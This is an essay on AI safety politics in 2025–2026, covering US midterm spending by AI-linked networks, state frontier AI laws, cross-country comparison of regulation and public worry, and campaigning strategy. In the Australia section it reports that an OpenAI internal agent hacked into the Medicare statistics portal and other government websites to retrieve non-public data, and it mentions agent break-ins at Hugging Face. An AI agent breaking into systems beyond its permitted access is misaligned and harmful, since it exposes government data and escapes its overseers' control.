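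Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network ran separate committees to support Republican and Democratic candidates.

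Their most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. Bores ran in the June Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. If these figures are comparable with the tracker's total, the primary accounted for almost 30% of it.

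Bores lost, as Leading the Future had wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. The result is therefore poor evidence that voters rejected AI safety. It is equally poor evidence that they demanded it, because Public First outspent its rival by nearly two to one and its candidate still came second. Leading the Future may still have deterred some state legislators from writing AI laws, since they now know that doing so could attract $8 million in hostile advertising.

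Leading the Future's largest effort in a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where two linked committees spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". According to Stan, most Republicans in close races lost regardless of which AI network had backed them. This suggests that being Republican hurt these candidates more than taking either side on AI. In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

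The two networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). This makes it hard to accept Public First's description of the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", because advertisements that did not mention regulation could not have led voters to choose between light and strict rules. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where its candidates would have won whatever it spent. Committees do this to build good relations with future members of Congress, and any effect will show in how those members vote on bills.

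Other groups did try to make AI itself the issue. Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation, attacked both Republicans and Democrats over their positions on AI. It also backed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, who wanted a new federal agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence. El-Sayed called AI the most important issue in the election, but he tied it to jobs and affordability. This argument fits the Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration.

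### Prices, Trump or AI?

Democrats took control of both chambers of Congress, and several commentators attributed this partly to AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. PBS News notes that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, three states with a great deal of data centre construction.

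The simplest rival explanation is that voters were unhappy with prices and with Trump. CBS News (2026), in its analysis of the exit polls, calls the election a referendum on the president and reports that people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats. Nearly two-thirds of voters blamed Trump for high prices, according to The Standard. In the Associated Press survey, about four in ten said they were voting to express opposition to him, and just under two in ten said they were voting to express support.

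Young voters and Hispanic voters moved towards Democrats across the country, and Democrats won governorships in Wisconsin and Nevada and a Senate seat in Maine. A national cause such as inflation explains such a broad shift more easily than local construction projects do. The National Memo's *Poll* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about crediting any single issue, which is that voters usually punish an unpopular president in midterm elections, and it is hard to separate support for the winners from anger at the losers. 54% of voters had an unfavourable view of the Democrats, only slightly fewer than the 59% who disliked the Republicans.

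The best evidence for an effect of AI on voting intentions comes from the August survey. Among people who opposed data centres in their communities, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. But Democrats were more likely to oppose data centres in the first place, with 76% opposed, compared with 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans.

Party loyalty could account for roughly two-thirds of the Democrats' lead among opponents of data centres. In ABC News' exit-poll tables, Democrats, Republicans and independents each made up about a third of voters, and 98%, 6% and 56% of them respectively voted for Democrats for the House. If each group had opposed data centres at the rate found in August, and the issue had not changed any votes, opponents would still have favoured Democrats by about 21 points. In the survey, the Democratic lead was about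 32 points among opponents who had chosen one of the two main parties. The comparison is crude because the August figures cover all adults, while the exit polls cover people who voted in November.

After accounting for party, ideology and demographic characteristics, the researchers still found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats. This makes it plausible that opposition influenced voting plans, but the article does not report how large the effect was. The voting preference may also have come first. An independent who disliked Trump may have turned against data centres because he promoted them, and someone who had already settled on a Democrat may have adopted that candidate's view.

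The two readings of the election also overlap, because some voters blamed data centres for higher electricity bills and so could have been voting about both prices and data centres. One respondent to the August survey claimed that local water and electricity prices had more than doubled since a data centre opened. A candidate could win this person over by talking about either subject, whether or not the data centre caused the increase.

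A better test would compare counties where companies had proposed data centres with otherwise similar counties where they had not. If Democrats gained more in the first group, particularly where their candidates had campaigned on data centres, there would be much stronger evidence that the issue helped them. On current evidence, AI, mainly through data centres, probably helped some Democrats slightly in an election they would have won anyway.

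### The laws came before the election campaign

The most important federal vote on AI took place on 1 July 2025, 16 months before the midterms. Republicans in Congress had tried to use a large budget bill to bar states from regulating AI for up to ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The Senate was less united than the margin suggests. Several senators who had supported a ban, including its leading advocate, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. Governors and attorneys general from both parties had objected to losing their powers, and campaigners for children's safety had also opposed the ban. These were organised groups with something specific to defend. The vote left states free to pass AI safety laws but did not itself create any.

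| Date | What happened | Does it bind developers of frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Senate removes a proposed ban on state AI laws | No, but states remain free to do so |
| September 2025 | California enacts a frontier AI law | Yes |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 |
| September 2026 | Six companies accept a White House accord | No |
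| November 2026 | Voters approve 40 local and state ballot measures | Only on where and how they build |

California's law requires the largest developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act requires safety plans and incident reports, and Illinois has a frontier AI law too. Breaking California's law carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a developer with billions of dollars in revenue. Neither California's law nor New York's requires a company to get permission before releasing a model.

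Both laws are also milder than earlier versions. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's law, had written a stricter bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated changes to the RAISE Act that brought it closer to California's law before she signed it. In each state, a committed legislator and a debate among experts led to a binding law while very few people named technology as the country's most important problem. Industry pressure helped to narrow both laws.

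This order of events is evidence against the view that AI safety policy needs high salience. The growth in campaigning came after the laws, so voters' attention cannot have been their main cause. Public opinion may still have mattered, because polls showing wide support for regulation made the laws safer to sign.

The federal government resisted state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

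### What Washington did with the attention

At the end of September 2026, five weeks before the election, Trump announced that the heads of Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had agreed to a set of safety principles. Among other things, the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems behaved as their designers intended. CNA reports that the accord states no consequences for a company that does not comply.

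The accord is the closest thing to a federal response to the growth in attention. Its timing suggests that the election played some part. Its content resembles what the public wanted, with the large difference that 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, which the accord does not do. Voters who saw a headline about auditors could easily have thought that the government had imposed such a requirement.

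Trump was under pressure from the industry as well as from voters. The summer's break-ins had embarrassed the companies, and some of their leaders were asking for a slower pace. A voluntary agreement let the White House show concern without giving up its argument that regulation would help China. The public is less persuaded by that argument. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

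The accord had not reassured most voters by early October. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which began about when Trump announced it, 57% of voters, including a third of Republicans, said that his administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. Members of Congress had failed to agree on an AI law and were expected to stay away from Washington until after the election.

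### Since the election

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but they will not be able to pass an AI law alone. By the morning after the election, ABC News had projected that they would hold 54 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a final vote, so at least six Republican senators would have to support an AI bill. Trump would also have to accept it, because overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

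Those senators would have some support among Republican voters, 61% of whom told Reuters/Ipsos that they favored stricter regulation of AI. But only 34% of voters backing Republican candidates had called AI very important to their vote. A Republican senator may worry more about a primary challenge from a candidate endorsed by Trump, or about money from Leading the Future, which still has just over $20 million.

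The first moves after the election concerned data centres. Sanders called for his national ban, and within days Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas. Together, these proposals could prevent companies from building at home and penalise them for building abroad. Neither would require anyone to test a frontier model or report an incident.

The Cato Institute expects disputes between Congress and the White House to block broad AI legislation, but sees room for agreement on narrower subjects such as data privacy, chatbots used by children, surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also expects more activity in the states, where legislators introduced over 1,000 AI-related bills in the last two sessions. Cato opposes most such bills, so it has a reason to stress how many there are. Most bills of any kind never become law.

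New governors may change state policy. Gina Hinojosa made data centres central to her campaign in Texas, and she and the new governors of Ohio and Georgia will face pressure to act on them soon. None of them made a comparable promise on frontier AI that voters are likely to remember. A governor could satisfy most of the people who voted on the issue by making data centres pay for their own electricity, while the companies using them continued to train the same models.

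## Do countries with more worried publics regulate AI more strictly?

Countries with more worried publics don't seem to regulate AI more strictly. The United States, Australia, Canada and Britain are all more worried than the median country in Pew's 2025 survey, and none has a national law on frontier AI in force. South Korea, the least worried of Pew's 25 countries, has one. The European Union has the strictest law, and the publics of its member countries range from fairly relaxed to very worried. But eight cases are too few to prove that worry makes no difference, and recent events in Australia suggest it may matter once something goes wrong.

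### Eight jurisdictions compared

| Jurisdiction | More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, 2025) | Name AI or technology as an important problem or issue, unprompted (2026) | Binding rules on advanced AI in force | What changed in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 1% | No federal law, but California's covers the largest developers | States strengthened rules and the White House resisted |
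| Australia | 49% | – | None | Ministers dropped planned rules in 2025 and promised new ones in 2026 |
| Canada | 45% | – | None | A bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| Britain | 39% | 2% | None | Ministers delayed a promised bill |
| European Union | Germany 29%, France 35%, Italy 50% | – | AI Act duties on general-purpose models | Model duties took effect, but the EU postponed "high-risk" duties |
| Japan | 28% | – | None with penalties | Parliament passed a light law in 2025 |
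| South Korea | 16% | – | AI Basic Act | The law took effect in January 2026, with fines suspended |
| China | Not surveyed | – | Rules on generative AI offered to the public | The government added rules |

A dash means there is no comparable figure. The salience column is nearly empty, which is a serious gap because the claim that public indifference weakens policy is mainly about salience. The table can only show whether countries with more worried publics have stricter rules.

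Pew did not survey China, but Stanford HAI reports that in Ipsos' 2025 survey, Chinese respondents were among the most excited about AI, and fewer than half were nervous about it. Ranking countries by worry about jobs instead would not add much support for the claim that countries with more worried publics regulate AI more strictly. In the same report, 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expected AI to eliminate jobs, while more than 60% of people in Japan and South Korea expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed.

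If anything, the table shows less regulation where people worry more, but this could easily be chance. Of the six individual countries with a Pew figure, only the least worried has a binding national law, and a country picked at random would be the least worried one time in six. The pattern also disappears if California's law counts as American regulation, because the United States, the most worried country, would then have binding rules too.

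Binding AI laws also vary widely in their penalties. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly £15,000), a negligible amount for a large developer.

### What the EU postponed

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT, so a wave of public alarm about chatbots cannot have prompted it. The original proposal mainly regulated particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants. Negotiators later added duties for general-purpose models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for those models. France and Germany had promising developers of their own, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Italy's government supported lighter rules even though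 Italians tied for most worried about AI in Pew's survey just over a year later.

The three governments lost that argument. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most capable models also have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

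The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, left those duties in place but postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing. These rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and lifts. The delay matters to people such as job applicants rejected by a faulty program, but it did not weaken AI safety policy in the sense of preventing serious harm from advanced models.

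Officials and critics disagree about the reason for the delay. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said companies needed technical standards before they could comply, and denied that the EU was backing down. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* cites reports of lobbying by American and European technology firms and complaints from Washington. Both accounts are probably right. The standards were late, and the German lawyer Joerg Heidrich, quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought the original deadline was practically impossible to meet. But late standards don't explain why the package also reduced paperwork for medium-sized companies. That change fits the package's stated aim of making Europe more competitive.

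Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues by contrast that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She thinks the EU made cosmetic changes and gave itself more time. If she is right, the same complaints will return before December 2027.

The Commission had proposed removing companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, but the European Parliament and the member states kept a weaker version, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They also restored a duty to register some systems and banned AI that creates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports. As in Britain, legislators acted most firmly against a harm that voters could easily picture.

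European opinion moved in the same direction as the law. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France, according to Stanford HAI. Lawmakers may have been responding to public opinion, but this is weak evidence that they were. The share also rose in China, by 9 points, while the government there was adding rules, and European officials did not mention a change in public opinion among their reasons for the delay.

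The Act also offers a crude test of the claim, because Germans and Italians live under the same law despite a 21-point difference in concern. That difference cannot explain how strict their shared rules are, but it might explain what each government adds to them. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and in September 2025 the country passed its own AI law, with prison sentences for harmful deepfakes. Those measures are consistent with a worried public, but Italy also resisted binding rules on the models themselves.

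### Three Asian laws without much public alarm

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, during the political crisis that followed the president's attempt to impose martial law. The act combined 19 bills, and much of it promotes the AI industry, which the government wants to make one of the world's top three. The act also requires developers of models trained with very large computing power to identify and reduce risks and to monitor safety incidents. Companies have to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI.

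Industrial ambition explains South Korea's AI law better than public fear does. A single national framework gives companies some certainty, and the fines for breaking it are low. When the act took effect in January 2026, the government suspended fines for at least a year. Still, most South Koreans had mixed feelings about AI, so legislators were not necessarily disregarding public opinion by regulating it.

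Japan's AI law of May 2025 created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister. It requires companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate harmful cases and give guidance, but it contains no fines and imposes almost nothing on developers. The government justified the law by citing public anxiety about AI and Japan's slow progress in developing and using the technology. Ministers seem to have treated anxiety as an obstacle to adoption that they could overcome by reassuring people.

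China has more AI rules than Japan or South Korea. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. The government added labelling rules for AI-generated content in September 2025, and an amended cybersecurity law with a section on AI took effect in January 2026. But the legislature dropped a general AI law from its plans in 2025.

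These rules do not show whether the Chinese government responds to public concern about AI, because many of them control what people can read and say, which the government would want to do whatever the public thought about AI. The 2023 rules also exempt systems that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, so they might not cover a dangerous model kept inside a laboratory. China covers risks such as loss of control mainly in a voluntary framework, so the number of its AI rules is a poor measure of how strict its AI safety policy is.

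### Canada's lapsed bill

Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have required companies to reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, but it left ministers to define most of these systems later. Critics objected to this and to the lack of consultation. The bill was still in committee in January 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament, which ended the bill along with all other unfinished government bills.

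The bill therefore died through an accident of timing, but the next government chose not to revive it. Evan Solomon, whom Mark Carney appointed as Canada's first AI minister, said in June 2025 that the country should move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". Economic growth and tension with Washington explain this better than public opinion does. That same month, Canada abandoned a tax on large technology companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Like Britain, Canada has an AI safety institute, founded in November 2024, but no AI law, although Canadians were more worried than Britons.

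### Australia changed course twice

In September 2024, Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI, including risk-management plans, testing and assessment by third parties. In December 2025, after Husic had lost his post, the government put the guardrails on hold and published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws. The plan did include A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, reports that large technology companies had objected to the guardrails and that the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, had suggested a pause.

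The government dropped the guardrails even though Australia was one of the most worried countries in Pew's survey that year and support for strict rules was rising in the Safe AI Campaign's polls. Voters who disliked the decision had few alternatives. The Greens called the plan a "toothless tiger", but the main opposition, the Coalition, called the lack of an AI act the only good thing about it. With both large parties opposed to an act, voters could not get one by switching between them.

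In July 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, changed direction, promising legally binding standards for AI and creating an Office of AI in his own department. His *AI in Australia's interests* is mainly about protecting artists' work and requiring data centres to pay for new power supplies and save water. It promised only that priorities for consumer safety would follow. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, was not surprised. She said in Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* that voluntary standards "aren't doing a lot".

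Nobody in the Australian government knew at that point that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents released to parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency, then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

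OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, but the company did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare read the message the next day. The news reached the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute nine days after the email, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public in late September. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered if the company had not sent the email.

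On 10 November the Australian government announced rules specifically for frontier AI companies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six planned duties, including security controls, independent evaluation of models and rapid reporting of incidents. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties". Ministers also accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. Mayger's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reports one proposal for a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm.

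Australia decided to legislate on AI before the breach, so the breach cannot explain that decision. It probably explains why the plans expanded from power and copyright to frontier models. The duty to quickly report incidents addresses exactly what went wrong between August and September. A parliamentary committee had cited the breach when it asked for most of these measures in October, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee had members from both main parties, and one of its leaders was a senator from the opposition, which had welcomed the lack of an AI act ten months earlier.

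Public concern may have made it safer for Australia's government to act after the breach without being enough to force action before it. A JWS Research poll in August, before Australians knew of the breach, found that 44% saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health* (2026) describes existing disputes with Washington over Australia's social media laws. It quotes Henry Fraser, who studies technology law at Queensland University of Technology. He thought ministers had either not expected an American backlash or decided that local concern made the risk worth taking. But any public concern in December 2025 did not keep the guardrails from being dropped.

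Australia also had something OpenAI and Anthropic wanted, since both were waiting for approval of large data centres where they planned to be the main customers. Both told the inquiry that they would accept a duty to report breaches, according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. The industry had fought the guardrails in 2025, but after the breach either company would have found it difficult to oppose a reporting rule in public.

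Criminals using AI tools were behind the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, so ministers responded by improving cyber defences. In Australia the intruder was a developer's own agent, and ministers could name the company responsible, so regulating developers was the obvious response. Two incidents that alarm the public equally can therefore lead to different laws. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee also recommended a regulator whose powers would include pausing risky training, according to the Society for Computers and Law, but by the start of December the British government had not committed to creating one.

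None of Australia's new duties is in force. Ministers plan to introduce the legislation in 2027 and have not defined a frontier AI company, a serious risk or a reportable incident. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the committee's final report makes 46 recommendations, including placing evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. The recommendations do not change current law. An Australian government has already abandoned one set of AI rules at the proposal stage, and this set could be dropped too.

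### What cross-national research can add

No published study appears to have measured whether AI laws become stricter after a country's public becomes more worried. The closest is a seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, who compared public preferences with the approaches of the EU, the US and China. They judged that the EU's approach, with its emphasis on safety, public authority and international cooperation, came closest to what people wanted. The American approach was the furthest away, even from Americans' own preferences. China's approach matched its public's preference for government control but fitted less well in other respects. They concluded that regulation is "systematically misaligned" with public demand.

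This evidence is about whether policy matches public opinion, not whether opinion influences policy. The EU could match German preferences because its officials favour caution too. The researchers also characterised each power's approach from existing literature, and someone who gave more weight to California's law might put the United States closer to its public. Germany was the only EU country in the survey.

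Their results are more useful on the link between worry and support for regulation. Individuals who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulation. This pattern did not hold between countries, since average support was highest in China, where surveys find little worry. People in China may want regulation because they expect their government to use it well, or because they are used to a state that regulates most things. A country's level of worry is therefore a poor predictor of how much regulation its people will accept.

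Researchers could test the claim properly by following many countries over several years:

strictness in a country this year = country effect + year effect + β × concern in that country last year + error

The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as legal tradition, and the year effect accounts for events that affect all of them, such as the release of ChatGPT. β then measures how much stricter a country's rules become after its public grows more worried than usual. Ipsos has asked about nervousness about AI in roughly 30 countries since 2022, so the opinion data exist. Scoring strictness is harder, because someone has to decide whether China's content rules count for more than a Californian reporting duty. EU members would also add less information than the same number of other countries, because they share most of their AI law.

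### Why eight cases cannot show the cause

The four worried countries without a national law are all mainly English-speaking, have common-law legal systems and are close to American technology companies, either as their home or as an ally and customer. Any of these traits could explain the lack of a law. Common-law countries, for example, may be more willing to let courts and existing regulators deal with a new technology before the legislature does.

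China's political system differs from those of the other seven countries, so its example cannot show what an elected government would do if its public were unworried. The United States and China have the largest AI industries, but the United States regulates developers lightly while China closely controls their public products. This suggests that a strong home industry does not lead to a single kind of policy. The effect of trade pressure is also hard to isolate. The US government has objected to technology rules in the EU, Canada and Australia, but only Canada has clearly given way, on a tax.

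With eight cases and at least five rival explanations, people can make almost any theory fit by choosing which differences to emphasise. Timing is another problem, because Pew measured concern in early 2025, after the EU and South Korea had passed their laws and Canada's bill had died. Strict rules might also lower concern by reassuring people, as the thermostat model predicts. This is more plausible for China, where rules had applied since 2023, than for South Korea, where the law was still a year from taking effect.

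### Starting rules and keeping them

Public worry is a poor predictor of which countries start regulating AI. The EU and Canada proposed their laws before ChatGPT made AI a common topic, and South Korea, Japan and China made rules with relatively little public alarm. In each case officials had other reasons to act, such as product safety, industrial policy and censorship.

Proposals died or stalled in Canada, Australia and Britain, where the public is more worried than in the median country, so worry was not enough to protect them. None of the laws in the table has been repealed, so there is still almost no evidence on whether public concern helps an existing law survive. The cases do suggest that a law is harder to weaken than a promise. The European Commission and the Australian government moved to ease AI rules within two weeks of each other in late 2025, under similar pressure from business.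 The Commission needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, which took eight months, and it had to drop some of its proposals, whereas Australian ministers only had to publish a plan.

Better evidence should arrive soon, because South Korea can start imposing fines in 2027 and the EU's high-risk duties are due that December. If public worry helps laws survive, South Korea, where people are less worried, should be more likely than the EU to extend its delay. If both delay again, or neither does, industry's readiness to comply would be a more plausible explanation.

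## Does more public attention help or harm AI safety policy?

Public attention seems to help AI safety policy most when it follows a specific failure and officials already have a workable remedy. At other times it can shift to a more visible problem, such as data centres, or fade before anyone passes a law. People who want stronger AI safety policy therefore disagree about whether to seek public attention. Some want to build a mass movement, while others would rather persuade officials and experts because they fear a movement would damage their credibility.

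### The case for public pressure

Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, British ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI. The count comes from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* by lgonza, who belongs to a network that works with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. These figures do not prove undue influence, since ministers have good reasons to meet companies, but a few campaigners with good arguments are clearly at a disadvantage.

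Supporters of a movement think that only voters, workers and customers can offset the industry's power. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that AI safety "will never have more power than the industry's hard power" unless it allies with groups that have power of their own. In the hypothetical constituency, a movement would try to persuade more of the 65 people who want an AI law to switch their vote to get one, so a politician who did nothing would lose more votes.

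Such a movement would start with issues that already anger people. John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about AI, told Transformer, "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination." His side roads include children's safety and data centres. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes a coalition against concentrated power, built in places such as town halls, unions and churches.

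McCoy also argues against trying to keep AI out of politics. He expects Congress to act on AI one way or another, and thinks the organised groups that take part will shape the law. If he is right, experts who avoid public campaigning will leave the debate to lobbyists and opponents of data centres rather than keep it calm.

### The case for quieter persuasion

Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that AI safety already has credible experts and a public that supports regulation without anyone organising it, and that a movement would put both at risk. He credits public support with helping to defeat the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025, because the ban's supporters could not dismiss the opposition as manufactured. In his account, a politician who sees 5,000 protesters cares less about their votes than about what the protest shows about wider public opinion, and it shows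 much less if opponents can prove that wealthy donors paid for the organising.

Leicht also expects other grievances to displace concern about AI safety. Few people would march about loss of control alone, so organisers would have to recruit people angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies, who might then set the agenda. A politician could satisfy them with a law that does nothing about frontier models, such as a local limit on data centres. Leicht would rather support groups with a narrow focus, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

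Movements are slow to change their demands, but AI rules go out of date quickly. Leicht's example is a limit on models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, which he thinks would already be unworkable. A bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar partly supports his point. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that it would pause work on systems above that threshold until a federal review process exists. But outdated thresholds are a problem for anyone who regulates AI. The EU's AI Act uses the same number to identify the general-purpose models that need the most oversight, and legislators chose it without a protest movement demanding it.

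People who campaign against present harms fear the opposite, that AI safety will take over their cause. In *The siren song of AI safety*, Chen urges them to "resist the broad political banner", because it could lead to a bureaucracy of auditors that never questions how companies collect data.

### How attention rises and fades

Anthony Downs described the usual course of public attention in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay about the rise of environmentalism. In his issue-attention cycle, experts worry about a problem before most people have heard of it. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which at first believes that the government could solve the problem if it tried hard enough. Enthusiasm fades as people realise what they would have to give up for a solution. Interest declines, a newer problem draws attention away, and the old one gets only brief bursts of attention.

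Downs thought this happened mainly to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many others, and stop being exciting to watch. AI meets the first two conditions for now, since it has directly harmed few people and half of Britons use it every week. It fits the third poorly because each new generation of models can surprise people, so the alarm of September 2026 could return several times.

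*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* asks whether intermittent political pressure is "durable enough to help shape broad, effective AI safeguards". Downs is partly reassuring on this point, noting that the institutions and programmes governments create while interest is high usually outlive it. So pressure may not have to last if it produces a law or an institution before it fades.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) explains why some events affect policy more than others. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm could follow, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. People who benefit from existing policy can normally keep a problem quiet. A focusing event makes that much harder, though it mainly helps those who are organised enough to use it.

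The break-in at Hugging Face fits only part of this definition. It was sudden and alarming, but the victim was a company that few voters know. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Luciana Berger, a House of Lords member who campaigns with ControlAI, as saying she "could not believe how far down I had to scroll" to find news of it. Politicians paid more attention. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley demanded answers to 16 questions about the attack and OpenAI's response.

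### What officials respond to

For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with The Future Society, a think tank, to email more than 7,300 American state legislators about AI. Some emails told a story and others offered expert information. Legislators engaged with the stories at least as much as with the expert information, even though AI is a technical subject. This counts against relying on expertise alone. But legislators who engage with an email may not vote for a bill, and the experiment did not vary how much the public cared.

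Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and about 500 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16. Attention to an issue can therefore rise suddenly without polarising it. The surveys cannot show that attention caused the change, because the technology had also improved, and they were conducted before AI became a campaign issue.

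Of these officials, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30% felt adequately informed. An official who wants regulation but does not know what it should contain will depend on whoever offers a draft, whether a campaigner, an expert or a company.

### What ControlAI can show for its briefings

ControlAI's work in the British Parliament relies more on persuasion than on pressure. Its staff brief lawmakers privately, then ask them to sign a statement that mentions the risk of extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI. García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three of the lawmakers she met signed, although people had told ControlAI that none would accept such strong wording. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures.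 About three full-time staff did this work.

ControlAI's campaign was among the fastest of its kind in recent British history, according to lgonza, who compared it with eight others. It gained about eight lawmakers a month if it began in December 2024, as lgonza assumes, or about six if it began in September 2024, the date García Martínez gives in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, whereas only about 46 of ControlAI's supporters were MPs. But unlike ControlAI, the People's Pledge had a popular cause and a sympathetic press from the start.

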